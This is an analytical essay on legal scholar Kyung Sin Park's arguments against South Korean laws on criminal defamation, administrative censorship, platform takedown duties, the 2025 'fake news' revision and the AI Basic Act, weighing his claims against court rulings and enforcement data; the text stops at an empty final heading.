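# Kyung Sin Park on Internet Freedom and AI Regulation in South Korea

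## Park's work and the South Korean speech law he opposes

Kyung Sin Park, who publishes in English as K.S. Park, is a professor at Korea University Law School and has long criticized how South Korea regulates the internet. He co-founded and directs Open Net, a digital rights organization that litigates and campaigns on free speech, privacy and internet access. South Korea's constitution protects free speech and forbids censorship, but its laws punish insults and some true statements. A public body can also ask internet companies to remove or block web pages without first going to a judge. Park has fought these restraints in court, in scholarship and, for three years, from inside the body that reviews online content. More recently, he has applied the same arguments to artificial intelligence, including the AI Basic Act, the general AI law that took effect in January 2026.

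Park studied physics at Harvard and law at UCLA. According to his CV on the website of the University of California, Irvine law school, he testified as an expert against the internet real-name law, which made users verify their identity before they posted, and the Constitutional Court struck it down. He also testified for a man jailed for retweeting North Korean government posts, whom the courts later acquitted. With the law center of PSPD, a South Korean civic group, he organized a suit against a major web portal that had given police a user's identity without a warrant. After the 2012 judgment, the large portals stopped complying with warrantless police requests for users' identities. Another suit won damages in 2010 from a copyright holder who had demanded, in bad faith, the removal of a video of a five-year-old girl humming and dancing to a pop song. Abroad, Park was a key drafter of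 the Manila Principles, a civil-society standard on when intermediaries (platforms, search engines and internet providers) should be held responsible for what their users post.

From 2011 to 2014 Park sat on the Korea Communications Standards Commission, the nine-member body that reviews broadcasts and online content, and often dissented. One disagreement led to his prosecution. In 2011 he posted pictures of male genitals on his blog, followed by Gustave Courbet's painting *L'Origine du monde*. He wanted to show that the commission treated any image of genitals as obscene, and that such a vague rule stifled expression. As Se-Woong Koo recounts in *Not All Genitalia Images Are Obscene*, the other eight commissioners sided against him, a trial court convicted him of disseminating obscene material, and a second court acquitted him. Six years after the posts, the Supreme Court rejected the prosecutors'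 appeal. The judges still considered the pictures obscene but excused the posting because its purpose was legitimate. Park told Koo that this reasoning shifted the burden of proof from prosecutors, who once had to show that an image lacked social value, to the person who posts it, who now has to think about how to justify it.

Open Net also campaigns against network usage fees, the charges telecom companies seek from online services for carrying their traffic. In a paper announced on Open Net's *OPEN TALKS* page, Park argues that the existing "sender pays" rule violates the US–Korea free trade agreement. Open Net says the rule also weakens competition among telecoms.

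### Two premises

Much of what Park writes about platforms, data and AI depends on two ideas. The first appears in his lecture slides, *Intermediary liability safe harbor*, where he says the internet's historical importance lies in "giving powerless people the tools of mass communication". Newspapers and television have limited space, and corporations or governments control them, so an elite speaks and everyone else listens. Park calls a country a formal democracy if everyone can vote but public debate works this way. A substantive democracy, he argues, also needs equality in communication. He cites two Constitutional Court cases in support. In the 2012 real-name case, the judges credited online speech with overcoming offline hierarchies of age, gender and social status. In a 2011 election case, they reasoned that people have to seek out online messages, which makes it harder for money to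 dominate.

That last argument suits the web of 2011 better than it suits feeds that select what a user sees next. The premise is also incomplete. In Park's typical case, a weak speaker criticizes a strong target, as when an employee exposes an abusive manager, but a crowd can use the same tools against a powerless private person. The premise is therefore a good reason to protect access to the internet, but it is not enough to decide which posts deserve protection.

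Here Park needs his second premise, which concerns the grounds for restricting speech. He sets it out in his South Korea chapter of *"That Violates My Policies"*, a report led by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) at the think tank The Future of Free Speech. He starts from John Stuart Mill's harm principle, that the state may restrain people only to prevent harm to others. Park argues that the law protects thinking and imagining because they do no such harm by themselves. In his view, speech loses protection when it is likely to cause an external harm or, in the American phrase he borrows, when it creates a "clear and present danger", but not merely because it is offensive or false.

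The falsity point comes from a 2009 case in which prosecutors charged Park Dae-sung, who blogged as Minerva, under a telecommunications law against spreading false news. K.S. Park testified as an expert, and a judge acquitted the blogger. In *Blogger acquittal shows South Korean appreciation for freedom of speech*, Youm (2009) wrote that few people doubted the charges were politically motivated. The Constitutional Court later struck down the false-news crime.

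Park's premise also requires a court to decide whether speech may be restricted. He writes in the 2025 chapter that the highest courts of many states treat restrictions imposed by an agency without judicial review as prior restraint. In his slides, he cites a 2009 French ruling against letting an agency cut off people's internet access and a 2022 Spanish ruling against an administrative order to block the website Women on Web. However, he accepts in the chapter that agencies may regulate speech under certain conditions, and he is more lenient toward safety measures aimed at a danger rather than at the speech itself.

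Park's opponents can cite the text of the South Korean constitution. Article 21 guarantees free speech and bans censorship, but its fourth paragraph forbids speech that violates the honor or rights of others or undermines public morals. Because this text lets the state protect honor and morality, Park cannot take his harm test directly from it. He can argue that international human rights law requires a narrower reading, since South Korea ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1990.

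Recent legislation has also moved away from Park's position. In December 2025 the National Assembly voted 170 to 3 to revise the Network Act, the main law on online content, as DW reported in *South Korea's 'fake news' law tests press autonomy* (2026). The revision, in force since July 7, 2026, lets courts award up to five times the actual damages for false or manipulated information online. Open Net had joined other civic groups in demanding a halt to the bill. A spokesperson for the small Progressive Party, quoted in ZUM News' *Progressives also call disinformation law unconstitutional*, objected that the criteria for harm to the public interest were unclear. This objection also matters for Park's test, because a law can be based on harm and still leave officials and judges to guess what counts as harm.

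### Criminal defamation and insult

Under Article 307 of the Criminal Act, a statement can be defamation even if it is true. Article 311 punishes insult, which requires no factual claim. The Network Act sets heavier penalties for online defamation: up to three years in prison or a fine of 30 million won for a true statement, and up to seven years or 70 million won for a false one, according to The Star's *South Korea's Cabinet green-lights fake news Bill, insurrection tribunal* (2025). Article 310 of the Criminal Act exempts true statements if a judge finds they were made solely for the public interest.

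Park objects that the state punishes people for these crimes where no wrongful harm has occurred. He adds in the chapter that prosecutors bring many cases, some of them to protect the reputations of high officials, including former president Yoon Suk Yeol. In a statement welcoming the repeal bills, Open Net (2025) says that people making MeToo accusations, consumers writing reviews, employees reporting abusive superiors, and victims of school violence have reason to keep quiet. It also argues that a reputation which survives only while the truth stays hidden is false or exaggerated, and that criminal punishment is a disproportionate way to protect it. An academic article, *A Reconsideration of Defamation by Stating True Facts*, also points to countersuits against victims of sexual violence as one of the cases that have exposed the law's problems.

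The Constitutional Court has nevertheless upheld both crimes. According to Park, its 2020 and 2021 rulings relied on the right of personality, which the court protects even against true statements and opinions. The judges split five to four in the 2021 ruling on truth defamation. The majority reasoned that damaging statements now spread fast and that a lost reputation is hard to restore. It also found that civil damages in South Korea deter less than punishment does, and that Article 310 already protects speech in the public interest. In an earlier decision, the *Punishment of Insult as Criminal Offense Case*, the court had upheld Article 311 against a complaint from a blogger facing prosecution for insulting posts.

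The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors compliance with the covenant, takes the opposite view, though its recommendations do not bind the Constitutional Court. In 2015 it advised South Korea to make truth an absolute defense and to abolish the crime of truth defamation. Open Net notes that in 2023 the committee asked the government to consider decriminalizing defamation altogether and at least to end imprisonment for it.

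Park's argument against criminal punishment is the stronger one. The public-interest exemption applies only after an investigation has begun, and the prospect of an investigation can be enough to deter someone from making a true statement. The court's point about weak civil damages is also less convincing now, because the legislature showed in the 2026 law on false information that it can raise damages when it wants a deterrent. Open Net's argument about false reputations is much narrower. It doesn't apply to people whose illness, sexual history or past victimization becomes public, because they had no false reputation to lose. Fear of such exposure can drive people out of public debate just as fear of prosecution can. Park's harm test leaves room to protect them without requiring prison sentences, since disclosing private facts can cause real injury.

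The bills before the National Assembly differ in how much they would repeal. In September 2025 the lawmaker Park Joo-min proposed abolishing truth defamation and insult in the Criminal Act, with a companion bill for the Network Act. Kim Yong-min proposed abolishing only truth defamation. A November bill from Shin Jung-hoon would keep the crime only for significant facts about private life. President Lee Jae Myung backed repeal that month, saying such cases "must be resolved through civil law", as quoted in VOI's *South Korean President Lee Jae Myung Will Not Implement Hate Speech*. The December revision of the Network Act still left truth defamation unchanged. Park Joo-min abstained from the vote and later cited the missing repeal.

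Another repeal bill followed on June 30, 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending Network Act including provisions on decriminalisation of true-fact defamation* (2026) lists it as under deliberation. In a Newspim article at the end of October on follow-up legislation to the July law, Park Min-kyung (2026) still described reform of truth defamation as the central unfinished task. Truth defamation was still a crime more than a year after the first of these bills, although repeal had presidential support and several sponsors.

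### Administrative censorship

The Standards Commission may ask platforms and internet providers to remove or block content, without finding that a crime has taken place, when this is "necessary for nurturing sound communication ethics". Park criticizes this standard in the 2025 chapter. It fails both halves of his test because it does not mention a victim or an injury, and because an agency applies it without a prior court decision. As a result, he writes, the commission has had many pages of legitimate civic discussion removed or blocked. He cites the South Korean block on Women on Web, which offers information about abortion and access to abortion pills.

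Courts have agreed with the critics in some cases. The Seoul High Court upheld a 2017 ruling that the commission had unlawfully blocked North Korea Tech, a site that reports on technology in the North, according to Freedom House's *South Korea*. Open Net successfully challenged the block on the file-sharing site 4shared in 2015. On December 11, 2025, the Supreme Court overturned what Open Net calls censorship orders by the National Election Commission.

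Courts review a block only after it takes effect and only if someone sues, though a defender of the system could cite the same judgments as proof that judicial review works. The publisher has to find a lawyer, and a foreign site or an anonymous user may never bother. In December 2014, Park and the lawmaker Yoo Seung-hui won passage of a law that requires the commission to hear users before it takes down their posts. The law is a partial remedy, because the commission still makes the decision. Park's demand for full court approval in advance is easier to accept for opinion and political information than for material such as intimate images posted without consent, where approval would be slow and each hour adds to the injury.

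The regulators have changed their names since Park served. In an October 2025 reorganization, the Korea Media and Communications Commission replaced the Korea Communications Commission, the government's broadcasting and telecom regulator. The Standards Commission became 방송미디어통신심의위원회, literally the Broadcasting, Media and Communications Deliberation Commission. Private complaints can also force platforms to take down posts under a separate part of the Network Act.

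### Data protection law against critics

South Korea has had a European-style data protection law since 2011. It restricts the processing of personal data unless the person consents or an exception applies, such as performance of a contract or protection of life. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, including an official's name alongside an account of what the official did. Data protection can therefore conflict with free expression, and European law provides exemptions in favor of expression. Park argues in the same chapter that South Korea enacted no comparably strong exemption and added a criminal provision that upsets the balance between using data and protecting the people it describes.

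The consequences fall on people who report wrongdoing. Park's chapter cites an article by his Open Net colleague Kyoungmi Oh about a court ruling that filing a police complaint violated the data protection law. If giving evidence to the police can be an offence, an employee who gives it to a journalist takes an even greater risk. In January 2024 police raided the Standards Commission's offices to find who had leaked the identities of people who had filed complaints there. Open Net linked the raid to the suppression of public interest disclosures and media coverage in a press release.

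The leak also shows why Park cannot simply put speech above privacy. People who complain to a public body may have good reason to expect their names to stay confidential, even if the public learns how the body handled their complaints. An exemption for public interest speech would have to weigh what a disclosure reveals about officials' conduct against the harm to the private people it names. According to Park, the present law gives too little weight to what disclosures reveal about officials. He sees the same imbalance when agencies refuse freedom of information requests on privacy grounds, and in the difficulty of obtaining South Korean court judgments, which he attributes to the combination of truth defamation and data protection law.

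## Platform liability for what users post

Article 44-2 of South Korea's Network Act requires platforms to act on private complaints about posts. Park agrees that platforms should combat unlawful posts, but he objects to the form of the rule. He argues that under the American and European systems, platforms remove posts after complaints to protect themselves from liability. South Korean legislators made this precaution mandatory, and platforms take down lawful posts as a result.

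### A condition or a command

Park's argument starts from the fact that nobody at a large platform reads each post before it appears. He writes in his 2014 paper *Intermediary liability* that if a platform were liable for posts it had never seen, it would have to monitor everything, and people could no longer publish without its approval. After a complaint, the platform knows that the post exists and that someone objects to it, but it may not know whether the post is unlawful. It also has little reason to find out, because a single post is worth almost nothing to it and leaving the post up is usually legally riskier than removing it.

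Under section 512 of the DMCA, a host that promptly removes material after a copyright notice is not liable for it. A host that ignores the notice loses this protection but breaks no separate rule, and the copyright owner still has to prove infringement in court. The EU rule, set out in Article 14 of the 2000 e-Commerce Directive and kept in the DSA, exempts a host that does not know about illegal content or that acts quickly once it knows. In *Social media governance* (2020), Park presented the EU version more favorably because a platform can receive a complaint, find it unconvincing and still claim the exemption.

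Article 102 of South Korea's Copyright Act follows these models. According to WILMAP, a Stanford database of intermediary liability laws, South Korea amended it twice in 2011 to reflect trade agreements with the EU and the United States. But Article 103 also requires a service that receives a takedown request to "immediately suspend" the copying or transmission. Park did not at first see this as a problem, and in his 2014 paper he called the scheme "quite similar" to the DMCA. He changed his mind after a seminar in May 2015. In *Seoul Seminar Reveals a Possible Korea-US FTA Violation in Korean Copyright Act* (2015), he distinguishes "incentivized" platforms, which may keep a post they consider lawful, from "obligated" platforms, which must take it down anyway.

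Article 44-2 of the Network Act, which covers defamation, privacy and similar complaints, protects platforms even less. It doesn't guarantee an exemption, so a court can still hold a platform that complies liable.

| Law | After a complaint | If the platform keeps the post |
|---|---|---|
| DMCA, section 512 (copyright) | The platform is exempt if it promptly removes the material | It loses the exemption, and ordinary copyright law applies |
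| EU e-Commerce Directive, Article 14, kept in the DSA (all illegal content) | The platform is exempt if it acts promptly once it knows the content is illegal | It keeps the exemption unless it knew of the illegality |
| South Korean Copyright Act, Articles 102 and 103 | Article 102 exempts a platform that removes the material immediately | It breaches the separate command in Article 103 |
| Network Act, Article 44-2 (defamation, privacy and other rights) | The platform "shall" delete the post, block it temporarily or take other necessary measures | It breaches the duty; even compliance only "may" reduce its liability |

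Park acknowledges that Article 44-2 can be read less strictly. Its first paragraph gives the right to complain to people "whose rights have been violated", so the duty could be limited to unlawful posts. A platform that kept a lawful post would then be in much the same position as one in Europe. But in 2012 the Constitutional Court upheld the article on the stricter reading and approved temporary blocks on information that merely might infringe someone's rights. The judges accepted that a block gravely restricts speech by taking away its timeliness, but they put reputation and privacy first because damaging information spreads easily online. Park replied that the judges had ignored how fast corrections can spread, and that liability in other media requires proof that the speech is unlawful.

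In 2009 South Korea's Supreme Court held Naver, Daum and two other portals liable for posts that accused a man of deserting his pregnant girlfriend, who later killed herself. The damages were small, between 5 million and 10 million won per company. But under the court's reasoning, a portal could be liable even without a complaint if a post was clearly unlawful and the company could evidently have known about it. Park argues that this forces platforms to monitor what users write.

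### One disputed post

Suppose a patient posts an accurate account of a botched operation, along with a photograph from the clinic's website. The clinic complains that the text is defamatory and that the photograph infringes its copyright.

In the United States, the platform can ignore the defamation complaint, because section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects it from liability for the user's words. It will probably remove the photograph to keep its DMCA protection. The patient can then send a counter-notice, and the platform restores the photograph after 10 to 14 business days unless the clinic sues. In the EU, the platform must consider both complaints but can leave the post up if it finds them unconvincing. If it removes the post, it must give the patient reasons and a way to appeal, and the patient can then go to an outside dispute body whose decisions do not bind the platform.

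In South Korea, the platform must remove the photograph under Article 103 and at least block the text under Article 44-2. The block can last up to 30 days. When Park described the practice in 2014, Daum kept posts blocked for the full 30 days, while Naver restored them when the author asked. The Network Act did not guarantee restoration, and in *Democratic Party's Push for the 'Korean-Style DSA'* (2025), Open Net still complained that platforms did not have to restore a post after an appeal.

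According to figures a lawmaker obtained in 2012, Naver took down 70,401 web addresses under Article 44-2 in 2008 and 123,079 in 2011. Over the same period, Daum's temporary blocks rose from 21,546 to 86,431. Park's examples of lawful posts that complainants targeted include criticism of a Seoul mayor's ban on assemblies in a public square and clips from a television report about the police chief's brother. These cases show that officials and politicians can use Article 44-2 against their critics. The totals do not show how often this happens, because they combine lawful and unlawful posts. They are also more than a decade old.

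Park proposes slightly rewording the Network Act so that it exempts platforms from liability if they remove posts, instead of ordering them to do so. Open Net's *Digital Platform Regulation* (2025) suggests beginning the command in Article 103 of the Copyright Act with "In order to be exempted from liability". Park also argues that the present wording may violate the US–Korea free trade agreement.

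The new wording would allow platforms to refuse a complaint, but many would probably keep removing posts. Open Net concedes that they have reason to do so even when the law doesn't require it, since users can rarely sue them for a removal. A firm exemption from liability would achieve more if it also covered platforms that restore a post after the author objects. The platform could then restore the patient's post without becoming liable to the clinic.

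### China, Japan and other comparisons

In *Comparison of Intermediary Liability Safe Harbours of China, Japan, and Korea* (2020), Park argues that China and South Korea inadvertently created rules that impose liability, although commentators in both countries describe them as safe harbors. In China, a platform is liable for unlawful content that it knows about or that a rights holder has reported. In *Social media governance*, he writes that Chinese courts tend to interpret both knowledge and notice broadly, which encourages platforms to censor in advance.

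Japan's 2001 law is worded as an exemption. A provider is not liable for an infringing post if removing it was technically impossible, or if the provider neither knew nor had reasonable grounds to know of the infringement. A provider that does not qualify for the exemption is not automatically liable, because the claimant still has to win under ordinary tort law. Park thinks a rule that imposes liability can be worse than no special rule, because an official complaint procedure invites more complaints. His comparison with South Korea explains the incentives well, but it relies on the wording of the statutes. He gives takedown counts for South Korea but not for Japan, so the comparison cannot show how much more lawful speech stays online in Japan.

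Germany and France later passed their own laws requiring platforms to remove posts. Germany's 2017 Network Enforcement Act gave large platforms 24 hours to remove manifestly unlawful posts after a complaint, with fines of up to 50 million euros. France passed a similar 24-hour rule, but its Constitutional Council struck it down in June 2020, partly because platforms would have had to decide difficult legal questions without a judge. Park makes the same objection to Article 44-2, but Open Net notes that the European laws were harsher because they penalized platforms for failing to remove a post.

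South Korea also requires platforms to search for some material before anyone complains. For example, they must compare uploaded videos with an official database of illegally filmed material. Lawmakers introduced this duty after the "Nth Room" case, in which abusers coerced victims into sexual acts and showed the footage to paying members of Telegram chatrooms. In his 2025 lecture *Evolution of intermediary liability safe harbor and its relationship to DSA*, Park raises the concern that this duty is general monitoring and could expand to other content. EFF, an American digital rights group, has also criticized South Korea's filtering duties.

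The objection is weaker here than for ordinary complaints, because a platform that matches a known file does not have to guess whether a new opinion is lawful, and every further copy injures the victim again. The EU's top court has allowed a comparable search for copies of a post that a court had found defamatory. But in South Korea an administrative body compiles the database, so a judge may not have ruled on the material.

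### What the appeal figures show

By July 2026 Park was more positive about mass removal. In his slides *How to make online world safe with technology*, he praises the DMCA because it rewards platforms for removing everything that complainants report and restoring everything that users appeal. Only 5–10% of reported posts lead to an appeal, he says, and the share is now even lower. He concludes that platforms take down the other 90–95% "without any issue with freedom of speech". He then compares the DMCA with the first two years of the DSA:

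| | DSA, two years | DMCA, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation decisions | 3 billion | 3.5 billion |
| Appeals | 165 million (5.5%) | less than 1% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 30% | more than 50% |

The DSA figures imply 49.5 million reversals, which agrees with the 50 million reversed decisions in the web address of the European Commission announcement Park links to. His DMCA figures come from the blog of a commercial vendor, DMCA Desk, and are best treated as rough estimates. The two columns also measure different things. DMCA removals follow copyright notices, whereas Park describes 99% of the DSA decisions as voluntary, which suggests that platforms were mostly enforcing their own rules.

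Even if all the figures are right, platforms may have wrongly removed posts that nobody appealed. Some users never notice a removal, and others lack the time or the nerve to challenge it. A DMCA counter-notice requires the user's name and address and a statement under penalty of perjury, which would deter many anonymous critics. People with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal, so the 30% reversal rate does not apply to all decisions. But if only 2% of the roughly 2.8 billion unappealed DSA decisions were mistaken, that would be about 57 million mistakes, more than the appeals corrected.

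Park's figures on outside mediation also weaken his inference. Only 1,840 disputes went to outside mediation under the DSA, and about half of those led to a different decision. He compares this number with the number of posts that platforms restored, but the users with a reason to seek mediation were those whose appeals had failed. There were about 115 million failed appeals, or roughly 63,000 for every dispute that went to mediation. Since so few users tried a procedure that succeeds about half the time, many of the others probably did not know about it or found it too much trouble.

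In 2014 Park argued that an author should not have to ask for a lawful post to be restored. He criticized Naver's system for protecting only people with the "Courage to Say Twice" what others dislike. The DSA figures better support the narrower claim that a right of appeal can correct tens of millions of mistakes. Article 44-2 did not give South Korean users a right of appeal.

### The 2025 revision of the Network Act

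The ruling Democratic Party presented its new law as a South Korean version of the DSA. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, traces the law to a party committee that announced the plan in September 2025 and singled out YouTube as a source of fake news.

*Korea Tightens Rules on False and Manipulated Information* (2025), by the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, summarizes the definitions. False information is wholly or partly untrue, while manipulated information is altered so that people mistake it for fact. The ban applies only if the person distributing the information knows it is false or manipulated, intends to cause harm or make an unjust profit, and infringes someone's rights or the public interest. Satire and parody are exempt.

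Fivefold damages apply only to people who post as a business. According to Shin & Kim, another law firm, they must have published at least three other items in the previous three months and earned revenue from posting. They also need at least 100,000 subscribers or an average of 100,000 monthly views. Courts can exempt posts in the public interest, and defendants can ask for an early ruling that a lawsuit is an attempt to silence legitimate criticism. The regulator, the Korea Media and Communications Commission, can fine a commercial poster up to 1 billion won for repeating information at least twice after a final judgment against that information.

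The platform duties apply to services averaging at least 1 million daily users. The regulator first named Naver, Kakao, Nate, DC Inside, Google, Meta, X and TikTok, as Park Ji-won (2026) reported in *Google, Meta, TikTok named under 'fake news' law*. These platforms must accept reports about illegal or false content, publish their policies and issue a transparency report every six months. A platform may remove the content, restrict it or dismiss the report. If it removes content, it must give reasons to both sides, who then have six months to object and can seek mediation, according to the regulator's answers in Jung's *Korea's 'fake news' law is in force* (2026). The regulator can order the removal of hate speech and other illegal content, and a platform that refuses without a legitimate reason can face criminal penalties.

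The law's supporters argue that disinformation divides the country and threatens its democracy. As Kim (2026) reported in *South Korean law targeting 'fake news' takes effect*, former president Yoon promoted unproven claims of election fraud from YouTube to defend his 2024 declaration of martial law. The regulator says that platforms, not officials, decide what counts as false. This addresses the fear of direct censorship better than it addresses Park's concern about cautious platforms. Naver and Kakao planned to send doubtful cases to their industry body, the Korea Internet Self-Governance Organization (KISO), according to Jung's *Korea's 'fake news' law set to redraw online speech rules* (2026).

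In his July slides, Park objects that the DSA creates no new category of prohibited speech and does not make platforms liable for what users post. Open Net likewise stresses that the DSA covers only illegal content. They are right that South Korea added a category of prohibited speech, but the ban requires more than falsehood. Park's harm test is therefore relevant mainly to the "public interest" ground, which he has long considered too vague and easy to abuse. He has a stronger case against the provision on ordinary damages. According to BKL's summary, people who negligently spread false information can owe such damages, and a court may award up to 50 million won when the loss is hard to prove. If courts treat hosting as distribution, platforms could face these claims too.

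Park also says the law subjects disinformation to takedown by an administrative body. But according to the National Assembly Research Service, which advises the legislature, the government can issue correction orders against illegal information, while platforms handle material that is merely false or manipulated. Park's claim is too broad, although the categories overlap because a false and defamatory post is illegal information. The contrast with Europe is also less sharp than his slides suggest, since he acknowledged in his 2025 lecture that the DSA tolerates removal orders from national administrative authorities.

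Park's comparison is most persuasive on the safe harbor, which South Korea's revision left out when it adopted procedures like those of the DSA. His July slides still list mandatory notice and takedown as current law. A large platform may now dismiss a report under the new procedure, but Article 44-2 still requires it to act when the complainant claims a violation of their own rights.

In August 2026 four Republican members of the US House Judiciary Committee called the law "modeled directly on the DSA" and a threat to online speech, Bahk (2026) reported in *Korea denies 'fake news' law discriminates against US tech firms*. South Korea's Foreign Ministry replied that no provision discriminates against American companies.

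### Enforcement since July 2026

The first reviews suggest a limited effect. Byun (2026) reported that KISO found none of the first 23 posts it examined met all the legal conditions. KISO also said that the feared chilling effect had not appeared in its cases. On September 22, it judged 3 of another 11 posts to be false or manipulated, according to Byun's October 2026 report. One promoted earthen beds by claiming that concrete floor heating had made South Korea the world's worst country for tuberculosis. Another passed off a different company's work as the advertiser's own, and the third used an AI-made newspaper page to distort the history of the 1980 Gwangju democracy movement. KISO asked its members to delete or block all three.

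The regulator has also struggled to supervise platforms. By September 8, only one of the nine designated companies, DC Inside, had submitted its policies and information on how it applied them (Seo, 2026). The regulator's chair, Kim Jong-cheol, told lawmakers that he lacked the means to compel the others.

These results do not show whether the law deters lawful speech. KISO reviews only posts that its members refer, so its figures leave out posts that platforms removed without asking it, as well as posts that people decided not to write. YouTube applies its own policies. The Research Service warned that combining criminal penalties, damages and fines could increase self-censorship, and that the law has too few safeguards against excessive removal. It proposed a separate online safety law under which platforms would first decide what content is illegal and the government would supervise them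 afterward. The platforms' six-monthly transparency reports could provide better evidence, since they must state how many reports each platform received about posts and what it did about them.

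## Park's case against the AI Basic Act and the deepfake bans

South Korea's AI Basic Act imposes duties on businesses that supply AI, with heavier duties for high-impact AI, such as AI used in hiring, lending and health care. Two other laws punish people for certain deepfakes, which are realistic images, video or sound made with AI. Park objects that all three laws burden expression because it is made with AI, even when it does no harm.

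### Automated thinking

In his October 2025 chapter, Park starts from the history of automation. Drivers, unlike walkers, need a license because a motor increases the risk of injuring someone. AI automates thinking and decision-making. Following Mill, Park holds that thinking by itself harms nobody, so he sees no inherent danger that automation could increase. He argues that any danger comes from what people use AI for, such as running a nuclear plant, and that the law should burden AI only in proportion to that danger.

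He adds that nobody regulated word processors or drawing programs, although they also amplify the harm that text and pictures can do. A writer who once consulted 20 books can now draw on a billion, and a ten-year-old can produce an article of similar quality. Park thinks the only change here is that AI lets more people do what an elite used to do.

But wider access can itself be dangerous, as Park's own comparison with driving suggests. Forging a convincing nude photograph of a classmate used to take skill, which kept most people from trying. Park can answer that the law should punish the forgery rather than restrict the tool, but that approach works less well for harms that a court can't repair afterward.

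A more serious difficulty is that the Act regulates products that businesses supply to others, not thinking. Park himself points out that it covers only "AI businesses" and does not cover research or other internal work. A person who thinks through a problem with a chatbot has no duties under it. A bank's loan-screening system is not private thought either, since it helps decide whether an applicant gets money. Park could reply that books and newspapers are also products, and the constitution still protects them. This reply works well for programs that write text or make pictures, but poorly for those that rank job applicants. His premise should therefore carry the most weight against the labeling rules and the least against the duties on high-impact AI.

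### What the Act requires

Park wrote before the government issued the January 2026 enforcement decree and guidelines, which settled several points the Act had left open. The table combines his account of the duties with those of two law firms, Shin & Kim (*AI Basic Act Update*, 2026) and Cooley (in a summary).

| Article | Duty | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | Tell users in advance that a product uses high-impact or generative AI; label generated output, including deepfakes | Fine of up to 30 million won for failing to give notice; corrective order for failing to label |
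| 32 | For the largest models, assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents and report the results to the science ministry | Corrective order |
| 33 | Check in advance whether a product is high-impact AI | No fine |
| 34 | For high-impact AI, plan for risks, explain results, protect users, keep humans in charge and keep records | Corrective order |
| 36 | For large foreign businesses, appoint a representative in South Korea | Fine of up to 30 million won |
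| 40 | Submit to ministry investigations and obey corrective orders | Fine of up to 30 million won |

Park says the Act sets no penalty for failing to label output or to take the safety measures in Article 32. That is true of the initial breach, but a business that then defies a corrective order can be fined.

The ministry has announced a grace period of at least one year for investigations and fines, until January 2027 or later. During this period, it investigates only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations. There is little evidence yet of how officials will use their powers.

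### Notices and labels

Park calls the notices and labels in Article 31 compelled speech. In his view, free speech lets people withhold their names and even encrypt their messages, so he doubts that the state can make them disclose their use of AI. His example is a journalist at a commercial outlet who uses ChatGPT to embellish an article. The Act defines AI goods broadly, as goods that a business used AI to develop, produce or distribute. Park concludes that the article would qualify, and that journalists, academics and novelists who write with an AI assistant would have to label their work or notify their readers.

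The ministry's guidelines suggest the opposite. According to Shin & Kim's February 2026 newsletter on the content industry, a person who only uses AI output to make their own content is a user, and the Act places no duties on users. The newsletter's example is someone who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora, but the same reasoning should apply to the journalist. A newspaper that offered its readers a chatbot would no longer be just a user. Park's reading was plausible when he wrote, and a court could still prefer it to the ministry's, but for now the journalist probably doesn't have to label the article.

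The objection still applies to companies that supply text and image generators, though the decree lightens their burden. A machine-readable watermark is enough for ordinary output. Deepfakes need a label that people can clearly recognize, but artistic works may carry it in a way that does not interfere with the audience's enjoyment. The comparison with anonymous speech is also inexact, because the label shows that AI made a picture but not who used the AI.

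Lawmakers may narrow the duty further. In July 2026 Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party proposed exempting simple editing, such as color correction or generating a background, as Ahn (2026) reported for iNews24. The proposal was one of nine bills to amend the Act that lawmakers filed between June 22 and August 3.

### Safety duties and high-impact AI

Article 32 applies to models whose training used more than a set amount of computation. Park thinks due process requires the government to give reason to believe that such models present a clear danger, and he objects that it has given none. He adds that a company that neglects its duties under the article could face civil liability.

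The decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs during training. According to Shin & Kim, the model must also use cutting-edge technology and be likely to have a widespread and significant impact on fundamental rights. The rule is thus closer to Park's own test than the bare compute limit he criticized. His standard of clear danger is also demanding here. Courts use it to decide when the state may suppress speech, whereas Article 32 requires a company to find out whether its product is dangerous. If the state had to prove the danger first, it would often need information that only the company has.

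Park objects that Article 33 makes every AI business check whether its product is high-impact, as if using AI were itself suspicious. He says this "effectively forces submission to the government of all AI businesses", and he compares it to censorship systems that make people reveal their thoughts to officials. But the business does the check itself, and both law firms describe asking the ministry for a ruling as optional. Businesses do face pressure to ask when the category is unclear, because a company that guesses wrong may later face an order under Article 34. Edaily (2026) reported that companies were still worried about the criteria for high-impact AI six months after the Act took effect.

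Park is much less critical of the duties on high-impact AI itself. A company must explain the system's results and the criteria behind them as far as technically possible, describe the training data, and put people in charge of the system. The decree also requires the company to keep its records for five years and publish the main points of its plans. In the chapter, Park compares the high-impact category to a law that punishes only speech creating a clear and present danger. Most of the listed fields already have strict rules, and he finds "one more layer of regulation" reasonable when machines make the decisions.

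Park sounded different in a speech in Nashville that same month, which Open Net (2025) published. He warned that the extra duties might make it harder to meet existing safety and fairness standards with AI, and so leave these fields "less safe and less fair". The two positions are compatible if the chapter is about what the state may do and the speech is about what it would be wise to do. To support the warning, though, Park would need a case in which the paperwork kept a hospital or a lender from adopting a system that was safer or fairer than its current practice, and he doesn't supply one.

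The category may also be less well contained than Park thinks. In CSET's English translation of the Act, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, the last item on the list covers other areas with a significant impact on life, safety and basic rights. The government can add such areas by presidential decree, without a new vote in the National Assembly.

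### Foreign companies and ministry orders

A foreign AI business without a South Korean office needs a representative there if it passes 1 trillion won in total revenue, 10 billion won in AI service revenue, or an average of 1 million daily users in the country. Park accepts similar rules for companies that handle personal data, because of the risk to privacy, but sees no such risk in the mere use of AI. He also says the rule abolishes a foreign company's right to communicate anonymously with South Koreans.

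This is one of his weakest objections. A company of that size is hardly anonymous, and a domestic company already has an address where the ministry can reach it. The representative mainly submits safety results and helps the company meet its duties on high-impact AI.

Park has a better case against Article 40, which lets the science ministry inspect premises, demand data and order a business to stop a practice that breaches the rules. According to Cooley, the ministry can also suspend a service that threatens safety. Park's objection to censorship without a judge's approval applies to these orders when they stop communication, though he concedes that labels do not block speech. An order to suspend a chatbot that millions of people use to find information would clearly raise this problem, while an order to fix a loan-screening system hardly would. Park's argument would support requiring quick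 court approval for orders like the chatbot suspension.

### Rights groups and industry

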